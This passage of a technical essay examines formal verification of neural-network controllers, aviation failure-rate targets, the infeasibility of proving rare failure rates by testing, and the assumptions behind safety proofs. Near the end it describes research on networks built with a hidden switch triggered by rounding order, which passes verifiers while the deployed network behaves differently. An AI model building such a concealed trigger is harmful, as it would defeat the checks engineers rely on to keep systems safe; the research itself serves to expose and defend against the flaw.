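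ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid the need for a candidate by dividing the state space into a finite number of cells and computing which cells the loop can reach from each in one time step. They then follow these links from the initial cells until no new cell appears. These cells together form an invariant set, so if none of them is unsafe, the loop is safe for all time.

The taxiing aircraft has two state variables, its distance from the centre line and its heading. Its controller steers from camera images. Nobody knows how to describe these images mathematically, so a second network generates an 8-by-16-pixel image from the two state variables and two extra numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof covers only images that this second network can generate.

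*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, August 2026) addresses the related question of which states allow at least one controller to keep a plant within its limits forever. Here the neural network is part of the plant model. The method starts with the whole permitted region and repeatedly removes every small box from which it finds no command that keeps the next state inside the remaining boxes, until no more boxes are removed. A second calculation identifies states from which no controller could succeed, leaving a band of undecided states between the two sets.

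One example is a car travelling at 6 metres per second that must stay within 0.75 metres of the centre of its lane. With steering limited to 5 or 10 degrees either way, the calculation took between 0.2 and 3.8 seconds. The other example is a small craft in a turbulent flow, in a square about 6.3 units wide. That calculation took 80 seconds on a grid of 1,024 cells per side and 34 minutes on a grid of 4,096. Both examples have two state variables. The results show where a safe controller is possible, but they don't prove that any particular trained controller is safe.

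Teuber and colleagues' work on the climb-or-descend advisories uses *differential dynamic logic*, a formal logic for systems that combine step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. The logic supplies a proof that any controller is safe for unlimited time if each of its decisions meets a certain condition. The remaining task is to show that the network meets this condition in every state the proof allows, which requires checking only single decisions. The two networks that passed can still hand over to one of the six that failed.

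### Training for a longer horizon

Invariant sets are hard to find for plants with many state variables. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) therefore kept the finite horizon and trained controllers to make it as long as possible. Training begins with a short horizon and extends it in stages. It repeatedly revisits states that violated the limits or came close, because a longer proof also has to cover all the earlier updates. If one controller can't handle every starting state, the method trains several and chooses one based on the starting state.

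| Task | State variables | Updates proved safe | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

The longer proof came with a lower reward in lane following, where the average was 214, compared with 383 for the best alternative. On the other tasks, the reward was similar to that of other methods.

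Wu and colleagues also simulated 500 updates from ten million starting states for each task, and none of the runs failed. They acknowledge that their guarantee is clearly weaker than the one an invariant set would give, but consider it more practical. But for the three-dimensional drone, the proof covers 15 of those 500 updates, and the evidence for the other 485 comes from simulation.

### What no algorithm can do

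Clavière and colleagues noted that reachability is undecidable for nonlinear plants. Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that it is undecidable even for a plant whose next state is simply the controller's command.

Their proof makes the loop act as a *two-counter machine*, a primitive computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can determine for every such program whether it will ever stop.

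The state of the loop consists of the current line number and the two counters. At each update the network carries out one instruction. It can identify the current line with ReLUs because, for whole numbers p, the expression ReLU(ReLU(p − n + 1) − 2ReLU(p − n)) equals 1 when p = n and 0 otherwise. The "unsafe" states are those at the line marked STOP. The loop reaches one of them exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that could settle every reachability question could also determine whether any such program stops.

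This requires only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state. One hidden layer is enough if the network has more inputs and spreads each instruction over seven updates.

The theorem rules out a tool that always gives a correct yes or no to questions about unlimited time. A tool can still settle particular systems, as with the 45 controllers above, or every question about a fixed number of updates when the plant is simple enough. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that for some plants, including those that switch between several linear rules, a search can eventually find every failure, but it may run forever if there is none.

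The theorem also implies that some safe loops of this kind have no invariant set that finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients can describe. If every safe loop had one, a computer could search for a failure and for such an invariant set at the same time, trying one candidate after another, and one of the two searches would always finish, which would contradict the theorem.

### A bound that has to hold for ever

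An invariant set extends the proof from a fixed horizon to all time. For the small loop, the same one-line calculation covers the 36,000 updates in an hour and those in a billion hours. The proof still applies only to a model, a particular set of starting states and a bounded disturbance. It also requires a much stronger assumption about the disturbance, because |w| ≤ 0.1 must now hold at every update for as long as the vehicle drives, rather than for one second. If gusts follow a normal distribution, for example, one will eventually exceed any bound the analyst chooses.

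A single violation may do no harm. While |x| is at most 0.2, one push of up to 0.9 leaves the vehicle in its lane. The whole lane is invariant for |w| ≤ 0.1, so the vehicle then returns towards the centre if the wind goes back to normal. But three pushes of 0.6 in a row, starting from 0.2, take the vehicle to 0.7, then 0.95, then 1.075, which is out of the lane.

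## What a failure-rate target demands, and why testing cannot show it

Whether three strong gusts in a row matter depends on how often they occur and how often the vehicle is allowed to leave its lane. Regulators or standards bodies set this allowed rate, called the failure-rate target. For example, the target for catastrophic failures of large airplanes is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

### Where the numbers come from

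The 10⁻⁹ target came from a rough calculation. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the airplane's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per ten million hours from all system failures together. They then assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an airplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them, which allows each one to occur once per billion flight hours.

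The target therefore applies to a failure condition, such as losing all pitch control, whatever faults cause it, rather than to a part or a program. The FAA's guidance also puts the target in words: nobody should expect the condition to occur in the whole operating life of all airplanes of one type. Under a separate rule, which has no number, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

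Other industries have similar scales. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D.

| Framework | Levels, mildest first | Failures must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| Large airplanes | minor, major, hazardous, catastrophic | 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
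| IEC 61508, continuous operation | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| IEC 61508, rarely needed functions | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10⁻¹, 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ per demand |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL B, C, D | 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁸ per hour |

The rows aren't directly comparable. For instance, the road-vehicle figures cover only random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out, not design errors.

### Per hour, per demand, per fleet

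If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one in t hours is

1 − e^(−λt)

which is very close to λt when λt is small. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a ten-hour flight has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that fly 50,000 hours each accumulates 5 × 10⁷ hours, so the chance that the condition ever occurs in that fleet is about 5%. That fits the FAA's wording. But if an airplane really had a hundred such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet's operators should expect five catastrophes.

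Equipment that acts only when needed has a target for failures per demand. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the example of the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The failure rate per hour is the probability of failure per demand times the number of demands per hour. If the reactor needed protection once a year, the Sizewell B target would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

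Collision-avoidance systems also respond to demands, in this case encounters with intruders. If a drone met an intruder once every ten flight hours, a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would allow one failure per hundred million encounters.

The small loop updates 36,000 times an hour, so 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per update. This conversion treats every update as a separate chance to fail, but in a control loop each state is nearly the same as the one before, and a failure often takes several bad updates.

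It may seem odd to give a trained network a failure probability at all, since it always returns the same command for the same input. Littlewood's answer is that the uncertainty lies in operation: nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next turn up. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expresses this as a sum over all possible inputs x:

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) P(x)

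Here 1_f(x) is 1 if the network's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. The coverage figure for ACAS Xu does not include P(x).

### Dividing a target among the parts

Suppose the small loop's vehicle has a target of 10⁻⁹ lane departures per hour. A failed position sensor, a failed computer, a jammed actuator or a wrong command from the network could each cause a departure on its own, so their rates add up. An engineer might allow 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each of the three pieces of hardware, which leaves 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the network.

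A sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours exceeds its share of the failure budget by a factor of 50,000. The usual remedy is to install two. If they fail independently, and the vehicle is lost only when both fail in the same hour, the rate drops to 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within budget. But if one failure in a hundred disables both sensors, perhaps because they share a power supply, the rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 500 times the budget.

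A second copy of the network brings no such benefit, because it would make the same mistake on the same input. Different versions don't fail independently either. Littlewood describes experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder. The extra version did help, but nobody could tell by how much in a particular case.

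Pai derives a failure target for a neural-network sign detector, part of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Missing a sign counts as a minor failure, since the pilots should also be looking, so the limit for the system is 10⁻³ per flight hour. After dividing this limit among the system's parts and accounting for an average of two signs per flight, Pai allows the detector a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

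The detector examines twelve images and reports a sign if it finds one in at least six of them. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If it misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, its failure probability is

Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, with i running from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and calculates that checking it takes at least 26,393 independent test samples.

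So a network that misses one image in ten can be good enough, and by the same formula, a miss rate of 2% per image would meet a target of 10⁻⁹. Both results depend heavily on the assumption that misses are independent, but fog that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next eleven as well. If all twelve images succeeded or failed together, a detector with a 10% miss rate per image would fail with probability 0.1, 500 times its limit.

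### Software gets a process instead

Pai's allocation departs from normal practice. Aviation engineers give numerical targets to hardware and leave errors in conventional software out of the calculation. Software instead gets a *development assurance level*, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much evidence developers must produce under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. They have to write down requirements, trace each one to code and back, review the results and test the code thoroughly, but no level requires them to measure a failure rate.

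This was deliberate. The committee that wrote DO-178B, the previous edition, looked for a way to set numerical limits on software errors and concluded that no available method gave trustworthy enough results.

Littlewood objects that readers of the standard can only assume that the recommended process delivers 10⁻⁹. Good practice is surely necessary, but there is no evidence that it is sufficient. Data on how reliable software is when built by a given process are scarce. Even good data would describe the average product of that process, and the next product might be worse.

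Littlewood grants that the service records of recent civil aircraft bear out what their builders had claimed. Engineers may well be reaching these failure rates, but they can't demonstrate it before the aircraft enters service.

Under the rules for ordinary software, a neural-network controller would therefore have to go through the required process, which is difficult for a neural network, but it would not need a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

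### Why the process fits trained networks badly

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the difficulties from the perspective of three aerospace companies. A network's intended behaviour comes largely from its training data, so there may be no written requirement to trace. Even where one exists, an engineer can't identify the weights that implement it. Developers also train the network on powerful computers that run different software from the aircraft's, and transferring it to the aircraft can introduce small differences.

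Testing is also much less informative for a neural network than for conventional code. In conventional code, engineers measure whether their tests have exercised every part of the program, because an unexercised branch may contain an error. In a network, every input passes through every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

In the small loop, two tests are enough even by a stricter measure, because inputs of 0.6 and −0.6 switch both ReLUs on and off. Both tests pass, since each command points back towards the centre. They would also pass on the more responsive vehicle that swings out of its lane.

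Pai expects regulators to require both an assurance level and numerical targets for learned components. Aviation has exempted ordinary software from numerical targets because nobody knew how to check whether software met them.

### The rules in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI regulations, a set of general rules, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

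In the meantime, applicants work from EASA's concept papers. These ask for *learning assurance*, which Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues describe in *MLEAP* as development assurance adapted to systems that learn from data. Developers must show, for example, that their data represent the intended operating conditions, and must give a numerical bound on how well the network's performance carries over to inputs it hasn't seen. But Galibert and colleagues warn that some of the measures behind these bounds get worse as actual performance on new inputs gets better.

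Two restrictions especially affect controllers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at level A or B, the levels for components whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The agency's early guidance also concentrated on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, but engineers often train controllers by reinforcement learning. The second restriction may loosen, because a draft concept paper that EASA released in June 2026 covers reinforcement learning and operations with no person present.

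Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), as a machine-learning companion to DO-178C. EUROCAE and SAE International are developing it jointly. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists 31 December 2026 and still marks the document as a draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the group couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. A report on reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027.

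The FAA has instead started with individual applications. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, proposed a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would be acceptable. The FAA is also uneasy about ED-324 because it focuses more on how developers build a network than on how to evaluate the finished one. The agency wants applicants to state properties such as the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the statistical confidence in its output.

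Therefore, neither the initial European guidance nor the first edition of the standard covers a network that is an aircraft's only protection against collision.

### What formal methods can contribute

Reachability analysis is a *formal method*, a mathematical technique for proving properties of a system. In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a study of how formal methods could support learning assurance. ForMuLA concludes that they can help check whether a network is stable, whether it is robust to disturbed inputs, and whether it behaves as intended. Each of these properties corresponds to objectives in EASA's guidance.

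The study's practical example is a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing, for use by maintenance crews on the ground. The researchers combined proofs with statistical techniques to assess the data and verify the network's behaviour.

This example is useful support for the kind of evidence EASA wants, but it involves no closed loop. A bearing estimator doesn't steer, so its outputs don't change its next inputs as a controller's do. Stability and robustness are also not the same as a failure rate, and EASA lists scalability as an unsolved problem.

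Opinions differ on how useful the methods will be. In the 2026 keynote *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov predicted that they would play a large role in putting machine learning on board aircraft. But the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that formal methods don't scale to large deep networks, so engineers have to fall back on testing.

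The disagreement arises partly because people have different networks in mind. The National Academies' examples are mostly vision systems that use very large models, while the controllers in the closed-loop competition are far smaller. Developers also can't be sure how much weight EASA will give a proof, because it sets objectives without saying which tools or methods satisfy them, as Werner (2026) points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*.

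### A million years of testing

Falling back on testing works for modest targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed how badly it works for strict ones. Their example is a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. This is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure has to be

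10 / (−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

A tester who simply waits for the first failure should expect to wait this long:

| Units on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten units. A single failure is also weak evidence of the failure rate, so a reliable estimate would take even longer.

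They also convert the requirement to a limit for each input. A ten-hour mission at ten inputs per second has 360,000 inputs, so the probability of failure on each one must be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A tester doesn't have to wait for a failure, though. A long enough run without one also supports a claim. If the true rate is λ, the probability of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of λ or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs this probability to be at most 0.05, so

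T ≥ −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

| Claimed limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

If the system fails even once during the test, the tester needs even more hours. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. Showing the Sizewell target of one failure in 1,000 demands then takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, which is practical. Littlewood notes that engineers ran a test ten times that size on the Sizewell software.

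The same rule applies to Bak and Tran's random encounters with a loss of vertical separation. A typical batch of 1.5 million encounters had no failures, so someone who ran only that batch could have claimed, with 95% confidence, that the system fails fewer than two times per million encounters. The claim would have been true, since all hundred batches together give a rate of about five per hundred million. But with one encounter every ten hours, the target allows only one failure per hundred million encounters. If real encounters resembled the simulated ones, the system would fail five times as often as the target allows, and the tester would have no sign of it.

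Littlewood argues that after a system has run for some number of hours without failing, one can claim, with no other evidence, only an even chance that it will run for that many more hours without failing.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Each fix made during debugging should make a program more reliable, and a statistical model can project the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years because the later faults cause failures so rarely.

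Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear once in roughly 5,000 years of use. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the hours since the last change. This is a particular problem for neural networks, because retraining to fix one mistake can change every weight.

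Testers could also run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli doubted that this would help, because checking an answer often takes longer than computing it. That argument is much weaker now for simple loops. Three billion hours of the small loop contain about 10¹⁴ updates, and hardware that simulated a billion updates per second would finish in about 30 hours.

Such a run measures the failure rate of the simulated loop under the gusts the programmer chose. Littlewood stresses that a reliability estimate is valid only if inputs occur as often in testing as in real use, and that a result from one environment can't be carried over to another. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the failures may come from gusts so rare that nobody has good data on them. Fast simulation removes the wait, but a valid estimate still requires knowing P(x) in its far tail.

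### Why proof is attractive

The effort needed for a proof doesn't depend on how rare the failure is. The proof holds for every starting state and gust it covers, so nobody has to know how often each one occurs. A search based on the same kind of analysis can also find failures too rare for random tests to expose, as Bak and Tran's did.

The alternative to estimating probabilities is to prove that the design never fails. Littlewood takes this option seriously but raises two objections, apart from the limited size of the problems that proof methods can handle. First, the formal specification may not capture what the engineers need, in which case a system can satisfy it and still fail. Second, the proof may contain a mistake. One could estimate the probability of a mistake, but it would be hard to use, because a wrong proof gives no indication of how often the system fails.

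## What the proof assumes, and the failure rate that follows

A proof that a control loop never fails applies only while its assumptions hold, so if the proof is correct and the vehicle fails, at least one assumption was false at the time. The failure rate therefore can't exceed the rate at which assumptions break, and finding that rate requires information that isn't in the proof.

### From a proof to a bound

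Let F be the event that the system fails during an hour of operation, and let A₁ to Aₙ be the assumptions of the proof, such as "no push exceeds 0.5 during this hour". The proof rules out any failure while all of them hold, so

P(F) = P(F | some Aᵢ is false) × P(some Aᵢ is false)

A conditional probability is never more than 1, which gives

P(F) ≤ P(some Aᵢ is false) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + … + P(Aₙ is false)

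If two assumptions break in the same hour, the sum counts that hour twice. The sum can therefore be too high but not too low, whether or not the assumptions are independent.

The proof does not give a value for the right-hand side. For example, the small loop provably stays in its lane forever if |w| is at most 0.5. That proof is equally valid in a sealed hall and in a steady wind, but the failure rates differ. In the hall, with no wind, the failure rate is zero. In a steady wind with w = 0.9 at every update, the vehicle moves from the centre to 0.9 and then to 1.35, so it fails within two tenths of a second.

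A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour thus limits how often the proof's assumptions may break in total. If nine assumptions share that limit equally, each may break only once in nine billion hours.

Doubt about the equations of motion is hard to express as a rate. Unlike gusts, which come and go, the equations are either good enough for a given vehicle or they aren't. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend judging separately how rarely the system fails and how confident anyone can be in that figure. Suppose engineers are 99% sure of their equations. To keep the average failure rate over both possibilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the vehicle must fail less than once in ten million hours even if the equations are wrong. The proof can't help show this because it assumes the equations are right.

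### The small loop in random wind

Now let w follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, independently at each update. The proof for all time needs |w| ≤ 0.5, which is five standard deviations. A single push exceeds that with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. An hour has 36,000 updates, so the expected number of violations per hour is

36,000 × 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.02

The assumption breaks about once every two days of driving, or about 0.02 times per hour. As a bound on the failure rate, that is twenty million times the target.

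An engineer could instead assume a limit that the wind almost never exceeds. The limit must be about 7.6 standard deviations, or 0.76, for the wind to exceed it less than 10⁻⁹ times per hour. But the loop isn't safe for all pushes of that size, since two in a row take the vehicle from the centre to 0.76 and then to 1.14.

| Largest push assumed | Standard deviations | Violations per hour | Proof with the exact map | Proof with linear bounds |
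|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 11,400 | yes | yes |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 447 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| 0.761 | 7.61 | 10⁻⁹ | no | no |

No row of the table has both a proof and an acceptable failure rate. The table also shows that loose bounds on the network limit the proof to smaller pushes. Linear bounds with slope 1/2 work only for pushes up to 0.25, and the wind exceeds that every eight seconds.

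The result depends heavily on the standard deviation of the wind. If it were 0.065 instead of 0.1, the same vehicle, network and proof would give about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is 40 million times lower and meets the target. But this figure relies on the normal distribution being accurate almost eight standard deviations from its centre. Checking that directly, with 95% confidence, would take three billion hours of wind data without a violation, which is as long as testing the vehicle itself would take.

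The bound counts every push above 0.5 as a failure, even though one push slightly above 0.5 usually does no harm. It is therefore not an estimate of how often the vehicle fails. With this wind, the vehicle actually leaves its lane far less than once in a billion hours.

### Starting states

In collision avoidance, the assumption about starting states can break once per encounter. As an illustration, suppose an aircraft meets an intruder once in 100 flight hours, and 9.7% of encounters begin outside the region that Clavière and colleagues proved safe. Even if every other assumption holds, the bound is

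0.01 × 0.097 ≈ 10⁻³ per hour

This is a million times the target. Meeting the target would require that no more than one encounter in ten million start outside the proved region. However, the 9.7% is a share of a grid, and real encounters may be distributed quite differently.

The proof also assumes that the system first detects the intruder at exactly 8,000 feet, while its own aircraft is flying straight. If the sensors don't detect the intruder until it is 5,000 feet away, the encounter starts outside the initial set. The assumption of two exact speeds, taken literally, is false in almost every real encounter. The bound then rises to the encounter rate of 0.01 per hour, which is what it would be without the proof.

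### Equations of motion

A safety proof carries over from a model to a real machine if the model allows everything that the machine can do. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call such a model *reachset-conformant*. For every test case m, which is a starting state with a sequence of inputs, and every time step k, it must satisfy

Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(real system) ⊆ Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(model)

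where Y is the set of reachable outputs. The model doesn't have to predict accurately. A crude model is fine if its uncertainty is wide enough to contain the real behaviour.

Engineers build such models by adding uncertainty to the equations so that the reachable sets enclose every measurement but stay as small as possible. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) does this for two robots that touch objects. Contact changes how a robot moves, so the model allows for uncertainty in both the motion and the switch between free movement and contact.

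The condition covers every possible test case, but engineers can measure only some of them. Lützow and Althoff point out that measurements can therefore check conformance for the samples taken but can't prove it in general. For example, they simulated the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system, with uncertainty inside its equations. They then fitted models to six-step runs, treating all the uncertainty as measurement error. On new runs, some measurements fell outside a fitted model's reachable set nine steps after the start.

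*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) quantifies the remaining doubt for a pendulum model built from 500 measured runs. With confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶, a new test case conforms to the model with a probability of at least 95%. Raising the 95% to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. The number of runs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the permitted share of violations, so allowing only one violation in a billion would take more than 20 billion runs. The guarantee also requires the new cases to come from the same distribution as the measured ones.

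Butler and Finelli's testing problem therefore also applies to the proof's assumptions. Someone has to observe the machine staying within the model for about as long as they would have had to observe it running without a crash, which is billions of hours. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) notes the same limit for reachable sets fitted directly to data, where the probability that a new run leaves the set can only be estimated from samples.

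Engineers can widen the model's uncertainty, but this makes the proof harder. Suppose the small loop's vehicle might respond 10% less strongly to steering, so the factor 0.5 becomes 0.45. The next state is then 0.55x + w, and the proof holds only for pushes up to 0.45. The wind exceeds that limit 0.24 times per hour, twelve times as often as it exceeds 0.5.

### Other aircraft

Clavière and colleagues assume that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. If an intruder flying at 600 feet per second instead turns at 3 degrees per second, the strongest turn the system can command for its own aircraft, it will be about 5,700 feet to the side of its expected path after 20 seconds. The unsafe set has a radius of only 500 feet.

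An analyst could treat the intruder's turns as a bounded disturbance, but the proof would then have to cover an intruder that deliberately steers towards the aircraft. Such an intruder may be impossible to avoid. The assumption matters in practice, because the two climb-or-descend networks that Teuber and colleagues proved safe were safe only against intruders in level flight.

A probability distribution for the intruder's behaviour would be hard to obtain and might not stay valid. For example, if both aircraft carry the system, each one's turns affect what the other does next. Clavière and colleagues leave that case to future work.

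### What the camera sees

When a controller steers from images, as on the taxiing aircraft, researchers replace the camera with a *surrogate*, a network that generates an image from the state. The proof then assumes that the surrogate could generate every real image.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett introduced surrogates that are easier to interpret in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026). Earlier surrogates varied their images with random numbers that had no physical meaning, so it was unclear which conditions a proof covered. The new surrogates use a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. The proof covers every image that the surrogate can generate within those ranges, even if conditions change at every step.

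The main test involved a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, starting up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. The researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. With an existing grayscale surrogate, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failing run in each of the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours of GPU time. This settled every cell CLIPPER had left undecided. With their own colour surrogate, they have so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498.

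Most of these failures would happen with any controller. The car in the model can decelerate at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared, so even with full braking from the first instant, it can't stop in time from about 32% of the starting states.

The guarantee applies to the surrogate, and Akinwande and colleagues state that nothing formally connects the surrogate to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested the surrogate only on simulated images. They measured its quality with a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. On images not used in training, the colour surrogate scored 0.82, compared with 0.49 for an older one. Nobody knows how to convert this score into the probability that a dirty lens or low sun produces an image outside the surrogate's range.

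The colour results also concern a modified controller. The original controller estimates distance with an attention-based network, which is hard to bound, so the researchers substituted a convolutional one. In ten hours of computing, they could prove 120 cells safe with the substitute and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the substitute's average error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the attention-based network.

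### Timing

Clavière and colleagues allow for the time the network needs to compute a command, but they assume the aircraft then changes its turn rate instantly. They describe this assumption as common in such models but not quite realistic.

Timing assumptions can change the answer, as they did for the single pendulum in the 2026 competition.

In the small loop, suppose each command arrives one update late, so that

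x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5x(k−1) + w(k)

Three pushes of 0.5 now take the vehicle from the centre to 0.5, then 1.0, then 1.25. A proof that covers all time from a start at the centre is possible only if no push exceeds 0.3. The random wind exceeds that limit 97 times an hour, whereas it exceeds the original limit once in two days. The network's weights are the same in both cases.

### Arithmetic

Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round their results, so the order of operations matters. In double precision with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel processors can change the order from one run to the next. Rounding can also remove a property that a proof relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in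 exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to search for inputs that violate a property that a verifier claims to have proved. Many later verifiers account for their own rounding errors, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that this guarantees correct bounds only for the ideal network, not for the one running on a particular machine. They built networks with a hidden switch that responds to the order or precision of the operations. The proof is correct for the ideal network, but the deployed network can behave completely differently. The attack worked against every verifier they tested.

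Such a network has to be designed maliciously, and in other networks rounding is often a minor issue. In the small loop, 32-bit rounding changes a number near 1 by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. An engineer can count this error as part of the disturbance, which lowers the tolerable push from 0.5 to about 0.4999999.

Larger networks need a systematic method for handling rounding errors. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) replaces each coefficient in the bounds with an interval meant to cover every rounding mode and order of operations. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. In 2025, Szász and colleagues nevertheless knew of no method that is sound when the order of operations varies unpredictably. They mention as an alternative fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors are easier to bound.

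Aircraft developers also have to show that the network on board matches the one they trained. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes several degrees of matching. The strictest is identical output down to the last bit, which requires control over the order of operations, the processor and the compiler. Even moving a number from a register to memory can round it. A looser option is to keep the trained network at least ε inside its error limit and show that the on-board version's output never differs from the trained network's by more than ε, so that the on-board version also stays within the limit. Valot and colleagues check this on a test dataset, so a reachability proof would still need a bound for all other inputs.

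### Hardware faults

Proofs normally assume that the computer, sensors and actuators work. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out that designers must also deal with temporary and permanent faults in learned components.

In the small loop, a single bit stores the sign of each weight. If a fault flips the sign of the second neuron's output weight, the network computes |x| instead of −x. The command then pushes a vehicle that is right of the centre further out, and each update multiplies the error by 1.5. A vehicle that starts at 0.1 leaves its lane after six updates, even without wind.

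Hardware faults at least have measured rates, so engineers can add those rates to the bound or reduce them with a backup, such as the second position sensor.

### The definition of failure

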